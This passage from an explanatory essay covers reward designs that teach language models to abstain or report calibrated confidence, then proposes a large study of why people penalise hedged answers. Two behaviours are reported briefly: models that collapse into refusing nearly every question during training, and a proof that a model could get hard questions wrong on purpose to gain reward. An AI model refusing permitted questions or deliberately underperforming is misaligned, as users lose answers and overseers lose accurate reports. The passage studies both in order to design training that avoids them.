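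A larger model collapsed just as quickly and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps before it partly recovered. Che and colleagues note that similar penalties in TruthRL and TIAR reduced false answers without runaway refusals, perhaps because the training questions were easier relative to the penalty. Other designs adjust the reward during training. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, the reward for refusing falls if the model refuses too much and rises if it refuses too little.

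Che and colleagues prefer to make the model answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold only afterwards. The system then withholds any answer whose confidence is too low. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a suitable reward by averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

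Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is q and the stated confidence is c, the average reward is 2cq − c². This is highest when c equals q, so either overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but only 0.27 if it reports 90%.

Che and colleagues prove that without the reward for being correct, a model could gain by getting hard questions wrong on purpose and truthfully reporting low confidence. They recommend giving correctness more weight than this formula does.

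With their version, the small model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended up answering 98%, with 94% accuracy. But the researchers measured confidence from the model's internal numbers, not from its words, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to write "probably" in the right places. All these training results also come from questions with known answers, and developers still need somebody's judgement to score a letter of condolence or a business plan.

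### A study that could separate the causes

None of these corrections shows whether professional or national norms cause the penalty. A study to test this would recruit, for example, doctors, lawyers and software engineers in each of three countries, using the same kind of agency in each country. Using different kinds of agency would repeat the problem in CREHate, where only the Americans were recruited through Mechanical Turk.

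Each participant would judge 20 matched pairs of plain and hedged answers, drawn from a pool of several hundred pairs. Some extra pairs would match plain answers with boosted ones. For a random half of the pairs, participants would see the correct answer first. They would also say what percentage they think "probably" and similar phrases mean.

The researchers would assign pay rules at random within each profession and country. Everyone would have an "unsure" button. Half the participants would read that they will receive full pay however often they press it, and the other half that repeated use may lead to rejected work. (The researchers would pay both groups in full.)

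Finally, participants would estimate how many of their colleagues would think less of someone who told a client "I don't know", and would earn a bonus if their estimate matched what colleagues said. A random half would learn the true figure before judging more pairs. This would test whether their choices depend on what they believe about colleagues, as Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires.

| Possible cause | What the study should find |
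|---|---|
| A norm | People who expect colleagues' disapproval choose plain wording more often, and less often after learning that colleagues are tolerant |
| Pay | The threat of rejected work increases choices of plain wording |
| Different readings of "probably" | Groups stop differing once the researchers compare people who give it the same percentage |
| Not knowing the answer | The preference disappears when participants see the correct answer |
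| A taste for short answers | Plain wording also beats boosted wording |

The study would have to be large, because the likely differences are small. Suppose one profession chooses plain wording 55% of the time and another 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent judgements needed from each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

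Twenty judgements by one person aren't independent, since someone who dislikes one hedge will probably dislike the next. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs about 4,530 judgements, or 227 people giving 20 each. If each person gave 100 instead, each group would still need about 170 people, and almost four times as many judgements.

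Nine groups of 227 make 2,043 people. If the researchers pooled the three countries, they would have 681 people in each profession and could detect a difference of about three points. Detecting a difference between 52% and 50% would require about 1,420 people per group. Testing whether the threat of rejected work affects one profession five points more than another would require about 450 people under each pay rule in each profession.
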